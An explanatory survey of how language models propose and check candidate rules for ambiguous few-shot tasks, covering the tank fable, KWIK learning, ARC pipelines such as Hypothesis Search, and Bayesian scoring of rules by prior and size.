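# Language models as proposers of hypotheses for ambiguous tasks and concepts

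## Ambiguous examples and the space of possible rules

Inductive ambiguity occurs when several plausible rules fit the same examples but disagree about new cases. It arises whenever a person teaches a child or a machine by example, because a handful of examples never singles out one rule. In one family of methods, a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a passage) reads the examples and writes candidate rules in English or computer code. A checker tests each candidate against the examples, and the system then either predicts from the candidates that pass or asks the person to choose among them. How far one can trust the result depends heavily on whether the candidates include the rule the person had in mind, and on how the language model's biases affect which rules it proposes.

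### The tank fable

The usual illustration is a fable about tanks. In the common version, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted the Army's photographs perfectly, including those not used in training, but did no better than chance on a new batch. Someone eventually noticed that all the photographs with tanks had been taken on sunny days and all those of empty forest on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

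The tank story is probably not true. The web essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of tellings, which contradict each other on the decade, the army, the kind of tank and even which pictures had clouds. Tellings that cite a source can usually be traced back only to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who themselves called the story a legend in 1992. It likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who recalled suggesting after a talk in the early 1960s that the speaker's network had only separated bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have established whether Fredkin was right.

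A true case of the same kind comes from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who had student workers photograph 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one box and hence one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects.

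Yudkowsky (2015), in *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an article on the collaborative site Arbital, drew a different lesson from the usual one, which is to take more care with data. A person looking at the labelled photographs could see at least three categories that somebody might mean: tanks, sunny days and bright pictures. No analysis of the photographs can determine which one was meant. The sensible thing is to ask, "Which of these possible categories did you mean?", and to describe the difference in words or produce new pictures that fit some of the categories but not others.

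A learner that asks for more labels may still settle on the wrong concept. Computer science has long had methods that let a learner query a person about cases near its current boundary, but Yudkowsky worries that these methods can refine the wrong idea. In his tank example, the learner would probably find brightness first because it is a very simple property. It would then show the user patches of pixels at intermediate brightness and ask about each. The user, unaware of what the learner is testing, would truthfully answer "not tanks" every time, and the learner would conclude that only very bright pictures count. The possibility that the label depends on the presence of a tank would never come up. The same problem arises in his other example, where a red strawberry, a red apple and a red cherry belong to the concept and a yellow carrot does not. "Red fruits", "red objects" and "fruits" all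 fit. Questions about increasingly orange apples will not distinguish "red fruits" from "red objects", but a question about a red brick will.

Of the remedies Yudkowsky suggested, the closest to current practice is to block the concept already learned and see whether the learner can find a substantially different one. A commenter on Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* doubts that this needs special machinery, arguing that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about the two classifications, so the difficulty is making the system care about asking. Another commenter replies that we can't rely on that ability while the system is also using induction to learn what a user is or wants. This objection still applies to language models, but less strongly, because they learn a good deal from human text about what people tend to mean before anyone gives them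 a task.

A system that notices that several rules fit its data must also choose which differences between them to ask about. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) imagines a system that learns what people value from labelled outcomes. If the examples show happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, the rule "human-shaped things that profess happiness" fits the data but also includes animatronic puppets. The system should notice that no example distinguishes the puppets from happy people. But it might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and ask whether brains are necessary only long after the programmers have lost interest. People find it obvious which question to ask first, but the system can't learn this from the labels.

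### Rules, extensions and weights

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) uses the number game, in which a person sees a few whole numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a secret concept and judges which others belong. For instance, the person might see only the number 16.

A *hypothesis*, or candidate rule, is a statement that picks out cases, such as "powers of two", "square numbers", "even numbers" or, in a less natural example from Ellis, "odds but also 16". A rule's *extension* is the set of cases it picks out. Among the numbers from 1 to 100, "powers of two" and "1 and everything you reach by doubling it" have the same extension: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The *hypothesis space* is every rule the learner could consider. If it includes a rule for every possible set of numbers from 1 to 100, then 2<sup>99</sup> of those sets contain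 16, roughly 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, and three further examples still leave 2<sup>96</sup>. *Realizability* is the assumption that the intended concept is somewhere in the space. The assumption fails if the learner considers only multiples and powers but the person meant "numbers around 20".

Because so many rules fit the examples, the learner needs a way to choose among them. The *prior* is a rule's plausibility before the learner sees any examples. It makes "even numbers" a better guess than "odds but also 16", although the two sets are almost the same size. The *likelihood* is how probable the examples are if the rule is true. The chance of drawing 16 at random is one in seven from the seven powers of two, but only one in fifty from the fifty even numbers. The *posterior* is the weight the learner gives a rule after combining its prior and likelihood. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people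 allow that 24 might belong and think 23 extremely unlikely, as if they gave most of the weight to "powers of two" and a little to "even numbers".

### What agreement among the survivors is worth

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists inductive ambiguity identification first among its eight topics. The goal is a learner that detects on its own when its training data leave a case undecided, and queries a person only then. In the agenda's version of the tank fable, a network trained to separate Soviet tanks in sunshine from American tanks under cloud should detect that its training data include no Soviet tanks on cloudy days.

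The most precise version of this idea in MIRI's agenda is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far. It answers a new case if the hypotheses agree; otherwise it outputs ⊥, meaning "ambiguous", and a person supplies the label. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk on the agenda, presents this as a game in which the right answer to each case is a probability, such as the chance that a human would label a picture "cat". The learner loses at once if an answer is off by more than a tolerance ε, and it must also avoid outputting ⊥ too often. It can win with high probability if its hypotheses form a small finite set or a low-dimensional linear family. For example, if a learner holds both "tank type" and "brightness" as hypotheses, they disagree on the first bright picture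 of an American tank, so it outputs ⊥ and the person's label rules out brightness.

All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the intended concept is among the hypotheses the learner is considering. In the example of the number 16, suppose the learner has kept only "square numbers" and "powers of two". These hypotheses disagree about 36, so the learner asks. They agree that 18 is excluded, so it doesn't ask. If the person meant "even numbers", the learner has confidently made a mistake with no warning. Agreement is reassuring only if the intended concept is among the remaining hypotheses, because otherwise they may all share an error. MIRI concedes that the set will not realistically contain the true model, because the hypotheses have to be small enough to fit inside the learner.

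Weaker assumptions are possible. Taylor and colleagues point to a variant of KWIK that tolerates some failures of realizability, but the number of labels it needs from the person can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses. The MIRI talk instead uses a "grain of truth" condition, which requires that *Q*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k* for every rule *f*, where *P*(*f*) is the probability that the true distribution gives to the rule, *Q*(*f*) is the learner's prior, and *k* is a fixed number. The learner may underestimate a rule's probability, but by no more than a factor of *k*. For a language model that writes rules, the natural counterpart is to require a reasonable chance that it will write down any rule a person might mean.

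### From rule grammars to sentences

Learners that search for explicit rules have traditionally searched within a small formal language that a researcher built for the task. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) pointed out in *Learning with Latent Language* that somebody must then hand-build the primitives for every rule the learner might need. This is feasible for editing strings of text, but for pictures it ranges from hard to impossible. Nobody can write out a program that recognises a small dog, although a network can learn to do it from captions. Ordinary language also makes the distinctions people find useful easier to express, so it takes less work to say "left of the circle" than to specify the average saturation of certain pixels in a certain column.

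Their method searches over strings of text for a description that fits the examples. The researchers use earlier tasks that come with descriptions to train an interpreter and a proposer. The interpreter takes a description and an input and returns an output, such as whether a picture matches "a blue shape near a yellow triangle". The proposer takes examples and writes a description. On a new task with no description, the proposer writes a fixed number of candidates, 10 for pictures and 100 for strings. The interpreter scores each candidate against the examples, and the system uses the best one to make predictions. On pictures of coloured shapes, where guessing gets 50%, the method reached 70% accuracy, against 64% for the best alternatives. On string editing it reached 76%, against 62%. In the string-editing validation tasks, searching over 100 candidates instead of drawing one raised accuracy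 from 66% to 80%.

The system's descriptions were less impressive than its predictions. On the picture task, they rarely matched the true descriptions, even when the system classified correctly. Detecting that the concept involved a circle was sometimes enough to classify correctly. A rule that picks out the wrong set of examples can look correct if no test case distinguishes it from the true rule.

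Andreas and colleagues had to train a new proposer for each domain. Ellis used Codex, an off-the-shelf language model for code, and kept a weighted list of rules, whereas the earlier method kept only the best one. With a prior fitted to human judgements, 50 to 100 proposals were enough to match people's answers in the number game closely, while the original model of the game considered more than 5,000 hypotheses. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) argues that related models either restrict the space of hypotheses in advance, which limits what they can learn, or need excessive sampling. In the paper's own model, each hypothesis pairs an English description with a Python program. On 250 list-processing tasks, this model tracked human accuracy far better with five proposals than a custom rule language did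 with a search of up to 500,000 programs. These results measure how closely a system resembles people, and such a system can still miss what one particular person meant.

### Four ways to miss the intended concept

Some concepts cannot be stated adequately. Ellis restricts the model to abstract concepts such as "prime numbers less than 30" and leaves out "dog" and "chewing", which depend on perception and movement. A language model can write the word "dog", but whatever interprets the word must then distinguish dogs from other things entirely on its own.

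A concept may also have a good statement that the proposer never writes. Ellis's predictions approximate the full calculation only if the sampled rules hold much of the posterior weight, and nothing guarantees that they do. Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, measured how often the correct rule is missed, using 100 tasks in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. In each trial a language model wrote 64 hypotheses, and at least one of them matched the true rule in only 46.4% of trials. A second step reduced the 64 to 8 and dropped the correct rule in about a quarter of the trials that had one, so it never reached the checker. The final programs nonetheless got the held-out case right 62.0% of the time. Some of them succeeded in trials where no written hypothesis was correct, and these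 successes raise the score without showing that the system had stated the rule.

The checker can also reject the right rule or misapply it. When Andreas and colleagues gave their system the true description of each picture concept, accuracy rose from 70% to only 78%. The remaining errors must come from the checker, since the system already had the right rule. Expressing rules as code removes much of this imprecision but adds a translation step, and a correct English rule can fail if the Python translation is faulty.

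Finally, the right rule can be on the list and pass every check, yet still be ranked below a wrong one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use a prior that favours short descriptions. This is sensible in general but would be unhelpful with the tank photographs, because "bright pictures" is shorter than "pictures with a tank partly hidden among trees" and both fit. On the list tasks, misjudgement and misranking seem to be minor problems. Parab and colleagues found that when a correct rule reached the program-writing step, the system solved the held-out case 95.9% of the time. But each of those tasks came with up to ten worked examples and a checker that runs the program, and few things people want to teach a machine are so easy to check.

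Asking the person a question can help when the correct rule is ranked too low, because the answer changes the weights, but it helps less when that rule is missing from the list. If the answer contradicts every remaining rule, it shows that the list is incomplete, and the learner can propose more rules. But if the remaining rules are all right about the cases the person sees, as the network in the fable was about the Army's held-back photographs, the learner gets no sign that a rule is missing.

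## How a language model generates candidate rules in words and code

Much of the research on getting the right rule among a model's candidates uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a few example pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and must produce the matching output exactly. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out the only coloured shape on a black grid and set two copies of it side by side.

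Every puzzle has its own rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles rely only on ideas young children already have, such as objects, simple arithmetic and basic topology. Two people who tried the hidden part of the original set, now known as ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. The harder ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, and at least two members of the public solved each of its evaluation puzzles.

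ARC's designers intend the examples to determine the answer, so a puzzle with two equally good rules would be a defect. ARC is therefore a good test of whether a system can find the intended rule, but a poor test of whether it notices when another rule fits the examples equally well.

### Hypothesis Search

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) has OpenAI's GPT-4 state a rule in English before writing any code. The prompt contains the puzzle's grids as arrays of numbers, plus two other puzzles with descriptions written by people. GPT-4 generates 64 descriptions per puzzle, at a setting that makes repeated answers vary. Testing a single description can cost up to $1.50, so the method then shortens the list. In the automatic version, GPT-4 condenses the 64 descriptions into 8. In another, a person reads all 64 and picks a correct one, if there is one.

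GPT-4 then writes eight Python functions for each remaining description, and the system runs them on the example pairs. If a function reproduces every output, the system applies it to the test grid. If none does, GPT-4 revises each function for up to three rounds, given either its error message or its wrong output and the correct one. If no function reproduces every output after that, the system uses the one that got the most pairs right.

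The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. In the first column below, GPT-4 answers directly from the examples. In the second, it writes programs without an English description. The figures are percentages of tasks or test cases solved.

| Tasks | Direct answer | Programs only | English, then programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (100 puzzles) | 17 | 23 | 30 |
| One-dimensional ARC (108) | 39.6 | 61.1 | 73.1 |
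| List functions (100) | 31 | 59 | 69 |
| String editing (89) | not tested | 94.3 | 94.3 |

The table may overstate how much the English step helps on ARC. Before revision, the version with English solved 24% of tasks, one percentage point more than the programs-only version. Revision raised its score to 30%, but Wang and colleagues describe no revision rounds for the programs-only version. The gains on one-dimensional ARC and on lists are more convincing, because there the version with English wrote no more programs than the version without.

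When GPT-4 applied an English description of the rule directly to the test grid, without writing code, it solved only 19% of the ARC puzzles. It did no better with descriptions that people had written.

The human reader found a correct description for only 49 of the 100 ARC puzzles. GPT-4 turned 33 of those descriptions into working programs, for an accuracy of 33%. The automatic summaries did slightly worse, partly because they were often vague. For example, one included an instruction to expand or duplicate the shapes "according to the specified pattern" without giving a pattern. Even with descriptions written by people for all 100 puzzles, accuracy was only 45%. This suggests that on ARC, writing the program was about as serious an obstacle as thinking of the rule.

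A program that reproduced all the examples almost always solved the test grid too; Wang and colleagues saw one exception. The tank photographs were very different, probably because each example contained less information. A photograph labeled "tank" eliminates only the rules that predict "no tank" for it, whereas a correct output grid can have hundreds of cells, and a wrong rule is unlikely to get them all right by luck.

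### Propose, select and refine

In Wang's pipeline the English description stays fixed while the code changes. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, revised the rule as well. In each round GPT-4 writes *N* candidate rules, and an interpreter (a program such as a grammar parser) turns the text of each rule *h* into a function *I*(*h*). The score of a rule is the share of the *k* known examples that it gets right:

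*s*(*h*) = (1/*k*) × the number of examples (*x*, *y*) for which *I*(*h*)(*x*) = *y*

GPT-4 then receives the best rule's mistakes and writes new candidates. The loop stops when a rule fits every example or after *T* rounds.

The researchers tried this in four domains. In the causal task, the solver must work out which objects set off a machine. In MiniSCAN, the solver gets 14 examples of made-up words with the sequences of colours they stand for, and must work out the grammar behind them. The other two domains are list functions and MiniARC, a version of ARC with grids reduced to five cells by five. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which GPT-4 got every test case right.

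| Domain | Direct answer | One rule, no revision | Five rules a round, up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal task | 28.0 | 45.0 | 59.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 0.0 | 46.0 | 85.0 |
| List functions | 39.6 | 42.4 | 61.2 |
| MiniARC | 13.8 | 3.8 | 14.6 |

The loop clearly works except on the grids, where it barely matches direct answers. Oddly, the system solved more MiniSCAN tasks with one rule a round and up to three rounds (95%) than it did with five rules a round. Qiu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the system picks whichever candidate best fits the known examples, and that rule may generalise less well. If fit is the only criterion, the system is more likely to pick an unintended rule when it has more candidates.

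GPT-4 was much worse at applying rules than at proposing them. When it replaced the interpreter and had to apply the rules it had written earlier, accuracy fell in every domain, and on MiniSCAN it fell from more than 80% of tasks to almost none. *An Incomplete Loop* (Liu, Neubig and Andreas, 2024) found a similar split between skills in four models. GPT-4-turbo got 30% of test cases right when it had to continue a linear function such as 20*x* − 13 from five examples, but 96% when it was given the formula. Across models, skill at proposing rules generally did not go with skill at learning from examples. So one cannot infer from a model's correct answers that it can state the rule, or from a correctly stated rule that the model will follow it.

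When revising a rule, GPT-4 tended to patch its first idea with exceptions instead of looking for another. On one list task, it first proposed "remove the value 2", then changed this to removing 6 if the list has a 6, and otherwise 2. A patched rule can fit more examples without getting closer to what the person meant. GPT-4 also did substantially worse on list functions when one or two numbers were changed in the output of one example out of eight. People's accuracy fell too, but by less.

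These results describe models from 2023 and 2024, and later systems have overcome some of the weaknesses, as their ARC scores show.

### Where the search fails on lists

Lists of numbers remove the difficulty of reading a grid, so other causes of failure are easier to see. Parab and colleagues ran Wang's pipeline on list functions with GPT-4o, a successor of GPT-4. Each of the 100 tasks has 11 trials, starting with no examples and adding one per trial, up to ten. Five runs gave 5,500 trials.

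The pipeline averaged 48.7% on the test cases, close to the 52.1% averaged by people in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o averaged 35.9% when it wrote a program directly. The pipeline and the people improved at a similar pace as they saw more examples. The pipeline solved more of the tasks at least once, but people were more reliable on the tasks they solved.

Most of the failures began with the proposals. In 2,098 trials no selected program got the held-out example right. The counts that Parab and colleagues give for each stage divide these failures as follows:

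- In 88%, none of the 64 hypotheses was correct.
- In 8%, a correct hypothesis was among the 64, but the summary dropped it.
- In 4%, a correct hypothesis survived the summary, but the programs still failed.

The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much the proposer contributed to the failures. It includes trials in which the model had seen no examples or only one, too few for anyone to know the rule. A language model also graded the hypotheses and accepted only those with exactly the same meaning as the reference description. The pipeline still got the held-out case right in 37% of the trials without a correct hypothesis. Many of these successes came from luck or from rules that were nearly right. Of the programs that passed the single held-out test, 45.4% did not implement the true rule.

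Wrong programs also passed the examples far more often than on ARC. In about a quarter of the trials where some program fitted all the examples, the system still got the held-out case wrong. Many of these failures probably came from the early trials, which gave a program few or no examples to fit. Still, the near-perfect record on ARC seems to be due to ARC itself rather than to the method of checking programs against examples.

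The losses from the summary step seem avoidable. The prompt asks the model to sort the 64 hypotheses into eight groups and merge each group into one rule, which can easily mix a correct rule with the incorrect ones in its group. Wang and colleagues skipped this step on the list tasks and generated one program for each of the 64 hypotheses, because a correct description almost always led to a correct program there. Revising the code rarely made up for a wrong hypothesis, producing a program that fitted all the examples in only 4.3% of such cases. It mostly repaired crashes and similar faults.

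A language model can fail to propose the correct rule even when its prompt contains enough examples to determine it. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rules for rewriting strings, such as "change *a* to *b* whenever it follows *b*". The rules came from families for which a known algorithm can efficiently recover the rule from a suitable set of examples, and the prompt included such a set. Even OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model of early 2025, struggled with the simplest families.

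### From thousands of programs to a single model

One remedy for a weak proposer is to take many more samples. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. About 5,000 were fresh attempts, and the other 3,000 were repairs of the 12 most promising attempts, which GPT-4o wrote after seeing how their output differed from the correct output. Greenblatt then chose answers by a vote among the programs that passed every example. This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles, with three answers allowed for each.

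Each doubling of the number of fresh attempts added about 3 percentage points. Without the repairs the system got 37%, and Greenblatt estimates that it would have needed 100,000 fresh samples per puzzle to reach 50%. Feedback from a checker therefore helped far more than blind sampling. Greenblatt also notes that some puzzles are still slightly ambiguous because a detail has a few sensible options, such as which of two colours to use. A solver with several attempts can try them.

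Jeremy Berman's 2024 system repaired programs through an evolutionary search, using the best programs of one generation as the starting point for the next. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC competitions, measured its score at 53.6% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote the programs, scored 14% without this evolutionary search.

A year later Berman replaced the Python with English. The rules of ARC-AGI-2 were often so intricate that programs for them became long and brittle, Berman (2025) explains in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. In the new system, xAI's model Grok-4 writes 30 sets of instructions for a puzzle. Other copies of Grok-4 follow each set on the example grids, and the system scores the set by how much of the output is correct. If none is perfect, Grok-4 revises the best five one at a time. If that fails too,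 it writes five more that combine the strengths of the top candidates. With at most 40 candidates per puzzle, the system reached 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, both records at the time.

The change of language may not have been decisive. At about the same time, Eric Pang built an evolutionary system that kept using Python and saved useful pieces of code for later puzzles. It came within a few points of Berman's system on both benchmarks.

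Search around a model continued to raise scores for some months. Chollet and colleagues checked a system by the company Poetiq that wrapped Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop of this kind. It raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, describes a system that reached 72.9% by having models from three companies write programs and then judging between the results. On the public puzzles, Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) reports 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Confluence Labs reports 97.9% with programs that language models write. Systems have also moved away from a fixed pipeline. Symbolica (2026) describes agents that propose a rule as a Python program, run it on the examples and decide for themselves what to try next.

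By late 2026 the strongest models hardly need such help. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and at 95.8%, 94.2% and 93.8% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates from the published test data that the average human tester solved at most 53% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

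External checks still help small models when computing power is limited. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) ran open models on four modest graphics cards for at most twelve hours. They raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on ARC-AGI-2 from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by changing how they ran the model rather than by training it further. One change was to have the model write a Python program after each answer and check it on the examples. The program then supplied a second answer, which was usually right when the program passed. A larger model with a tool for checking programs reached 56.67%.

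The strongest systems still propose rules and check them. Chollet and colleagues point to reasoning models' written working, in which a model tries a rule, finds that it fails on some row of the grid and starts again. But the model usually gives only one answer at the end. A system meant to ask a person "which of these did you mean?" also needs the alternatives, and a high ARC score is no evidence that the model would list them. A correct grid also doesn't prove that the model used the intended rule. Researchers have tested this separately with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles.

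### Words, code or both

Code has the great advantage that a computer can run it and get the same result every time. This also lets us compare what different rules do across the same inputs. When Nguyen and Trinh generated puzzles for training, they began with 89,600 candidate programs, all written differently. They ran the programs on a fixed set of test grids and removed 5,705 that behaved exactly like another program, then 29,423 more that did so once the grids were rotated or reflected. A long list of candidate rules can therefore contain far fewer real alternatives than it seems to, and there is no equally direct way to check this when the rules are written in English.

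Running the rules also helps in choosing good examples. Nguyen and Trinh accepted a puzzle of six grid pairs only if each of a set of alternative rules failed on at least two of the pairs. The set included up to eight similar rules and every rule that differed from the true one in a single element. Twelve simple shortcuts, such as copying the input, also had to fail. About 30% of the rules they tried never yielded a puzzle that met these conditions, even with a computer proposing the grids. A person who picks three or four examples by hand will seldom test them this thoroughly.

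Some rules are awkward to program. In one ARC puzzle described by Wang and colleagues, the solver must recognise an irregular shape and fill it in an irregular way. GPT-4 had the correct description but could not write the program, which Wang and colleagues think would be hard for a person too. Such rules are easier to state in English because readers can fill in much of the detail themselves. For one of Qiu's puzzles, a person wrote that the object drops and any full row then disappears, as in Tetris, whereas GPT-4 gave a string of conditions about which neighbouring cells contain a 0 or a 1.

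A model can also misinterpret an English description. In another of Wang's puzzles, a person's description mentioned a "color pattern on the left side". GPT-4 took this to mean the first three columns and wrote a faulty program. GPT-4's own description said "3x3 colored square", and from that it wrote a correct program. A sentence picks out a definite set of cases only once someone or something interprets it, so the rule a person approves in English may not be the rule the machine applies. Berman's system avoids the translation into code but has a similar problem. A low score for a set of instructions can mean either that the instructions are wrong or that Grok-4 made a mistake in following them.

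Using both words and code is a reasonable compromise. Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that the prior should apply to something like language, because how natural a rule sounds in words is a good guide to how plausible it is, while programs are better for checking how well a rule fits the data. The combination requires an extra translation step. This was worthwhile on Wang's list tasks, where going through English added ten points, but it added nothing on the string-editing tasks, because GPT-4 could already write nearly all of the programs directly.

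### Step-by-step reasoning

Two studies from spring 2025 found that reasoning before answering can make language models worse at inferring rules from examples. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, showed eight models short records of legal play in chess, poker, dice and blackjack, and asked for the rules. Some rules were standard and others were invented, such as a chess piece that moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models got more than 90% of the standard rules. On one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which answer without long reasoning, scored 55 to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) likewise reports that step-by-step prompting made models worse at learning from examples in the prompt. Models trained for long reasoning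 used 40 times as much text and did no better than ordinary models that answered immediately.

Jin and colleagues explain this with a simple model of accumulating error. Let *e<sub>k</sub>* be the distance between the model's belief and the truth after step *k*. Then

*e<sub>k</sub>* = (1 − *γ<sub>k</sub>α<sub>k</sub>*) *e<sub>k−1</sub>* − *γ<sub>k</sub>ε<sub>k</sub>*

where *α<sub>k</sub>* measures how relevant the question asked at that step is, *γ<sub>k</sub>* is how far the belief moves in response, and *ε<sub>k</sub>* is random error in the answer. Good questions shrink the old error, and every step adds some new error. On their assumptions, the expected error first falls and then rises as the reasoning gets longer, so there is a best length. The result does not establish that real models reason past that point.

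Between 40% and 61% of the reasoning failures, depending on the game and model, came from doing arithmetic where it made no sense, such as on the suits of cards. Models also generalised from too few moves or made up constraints that the record didn't support. The researchers then gave the models a fixed outline (list the pieces or cards, propose rules, check them), worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. These changes raised accuracy by 20 to 40% on several invented rules in chess and dice.

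This evidence against reasoning is weaker than it looks, because the comparison is mostly between different models, and two of the four reasoning models had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it judged whether the stated rules were correct. The ARC results favor reasoning and include a cleaner comparison. Nguyen and Trinh cite ARC Prize's measurements of Qwen3.8-27B on ARC-AGI-2, where the same model scored 22.8% at its low reasoning setting and 42.4% at its highest.

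The disagreement may be partly due to the kind of evidence in the examples. In an ARC puzzle, a model can catch its mistakes by applying a tentative rule to an example and comparing the result with the correct grid. The game records show only legal play, so if a model concludes that a piece may move any distance when the true limit is three squares, no move in the record will contradict it. More reasoning may then only make the wrong rule more elaborate.

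## Scoring candidate rules by fit and plausibility

A checker removes the rules that contradict the examples, but it cannot choose among the rules that remain. Suppose that in the number game, all 2<sup>96</sup> sets that contain 16, 8, 2 and 64 are equally plausible. Half of them contain 32, so the probability that 32 belongs to the concept is one half. The same is true of 23 and every other number outside the examples. Further examples shorten the list of sets, but the probability stays at one half for every number not yet given as an example. Murphy's lecture notes, *Bayesian concept learning cont'd*, conclude that a learner cannot learn efficiently if it starts by treating all 2<sup>100</sup> sets as equally plausible.

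A shorter list of sensible rules avoids the permanent tie, but a plain consistency check still wastes information. The original number game experiment, in Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), measured this loss. Tenenbaum used 5,083 hand-built rules to predict eight people's average ratings of how likely each number was to belong. Of these rules, 5,050 were intervals of consecutive numbers, and the rest were mathematical properties such as being prime or a multiple of ten. Seventy-four of the intervals contain 16, 8, 2 and 64.

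The full model, which weighted every rule by its prior and its likelihood, made predictions that accounted for 91% of the variation in people's answers (an R² of 0.91). R² was 0.74 when the likelihood only recorded whether a rule fitted, and 0.47 when the predictions always used the smallest rule that fitted.

### The size of a rule as evidence

Ellis uses the same calculation but has a language model supply the rules. For a rule *C* and examples *X*<sub>1</sub> to *X<sub>K</sub>*, the posterior is

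*p*(*C* | *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X<sub>K</sub>*) ∝ *p*(*C*) × *p*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | *C*) × … × *p*(*X<sub>K</sub>* | *C*)

Here *p*(*C*) is the prior, and each of the other factors is the likelihood of one example. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The learner computes the product for every rule, then divides each product by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

For the number game, Ellis assumes that each example is usually a random draw from the concept, but with a small probability *ε* is a random draw from all the numbers from 1 to 100. If the rule has |*C*| members and includes the number *X*, then

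*p*(*X* | *C*) = (1 − *ε*)/|*C*| + *ε*/100

If the rule excludes *X*, only the *ε*/100 remains.

Suppose that *ε* is 0 and all rules have the same prior. The table compares some rules after the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64.

| Rule | Members | Probability of the four examples | Compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2, 8, 16 or 64" | 4 | 1 in 256 | 9.4 times as high |
| "Powers of two except 32" | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | 1.85 times as high |
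| "Powers of two" | 7 | 1 in 2,401 | the same |
| "Even numbers" | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | about 2,600 times lower |
| "Any number up to 100" | 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 42,000 times lower |

"Powers of two" beats "even numbers" by (50/7)<sup>4</sup>, or about 2,600 to 1, although both fit all four examples. If the person had meant even numbers, it would be a remarkable coincidence that every example was a power of two. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*: smaller rules gain on larger ones, and their lead grows exponentially with the number of examples. After the single example 16, the lead is only about 7 to 1. (Course notes from Ben-Gurion University, *Bayesian Concept Learning*, put the lead after four examples at 5,000 to 1, apparently because they don't count 1 as a power of two.)

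People seem to use the same principle when they learn words. Tenenbaum showed people photographs labelled with a made-up word such as "blicket". After one picture of a dalmatian, they were unsure how broadly the word applied. After three dalmatians, they mostly took it to mean dalmatians, because three random dogs would be unlikely to share a breed.

Sometimes no rule is much smaller than the others. The numbers 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit "16 to 23", which has eight members, and "15 to 24", which has ten. The smaller interval scores only (10/8)<sup>4</sup>, or about 2.4, times as high, and many other intervals score nearly as well. The learner therefore does best to average over the rules. The probability that a new number belongs is the total weight of the rules that include it, and it falls gradually for numbers further from the examples. People's ratings fell in much the same way.

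### Why fit alone favours bad rules

The top two rows of the table show what goes wrong without a prior. "Powers of two except 32" fits slightly better than "powers of two", by (7/6)<sup>4</sup>, or 1.85 to 1, because it has one fewer member. A rule that just lists the examples fits best. The four numbers give no evidence against these rules, so the learner can reject them only because they were implausible to begin with.

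Suppose the candidates are "powers of two", "powers of two except 32" and "even numbers". With equal priors, the rule with the exception gets 65% of the weight and "powers of two" gets 35%, so the learner thinks 32 probably does not belong. If the rule with the exception has a prior 100 times lower than each of the other two, the probability that 32 belongs rises to 98%.

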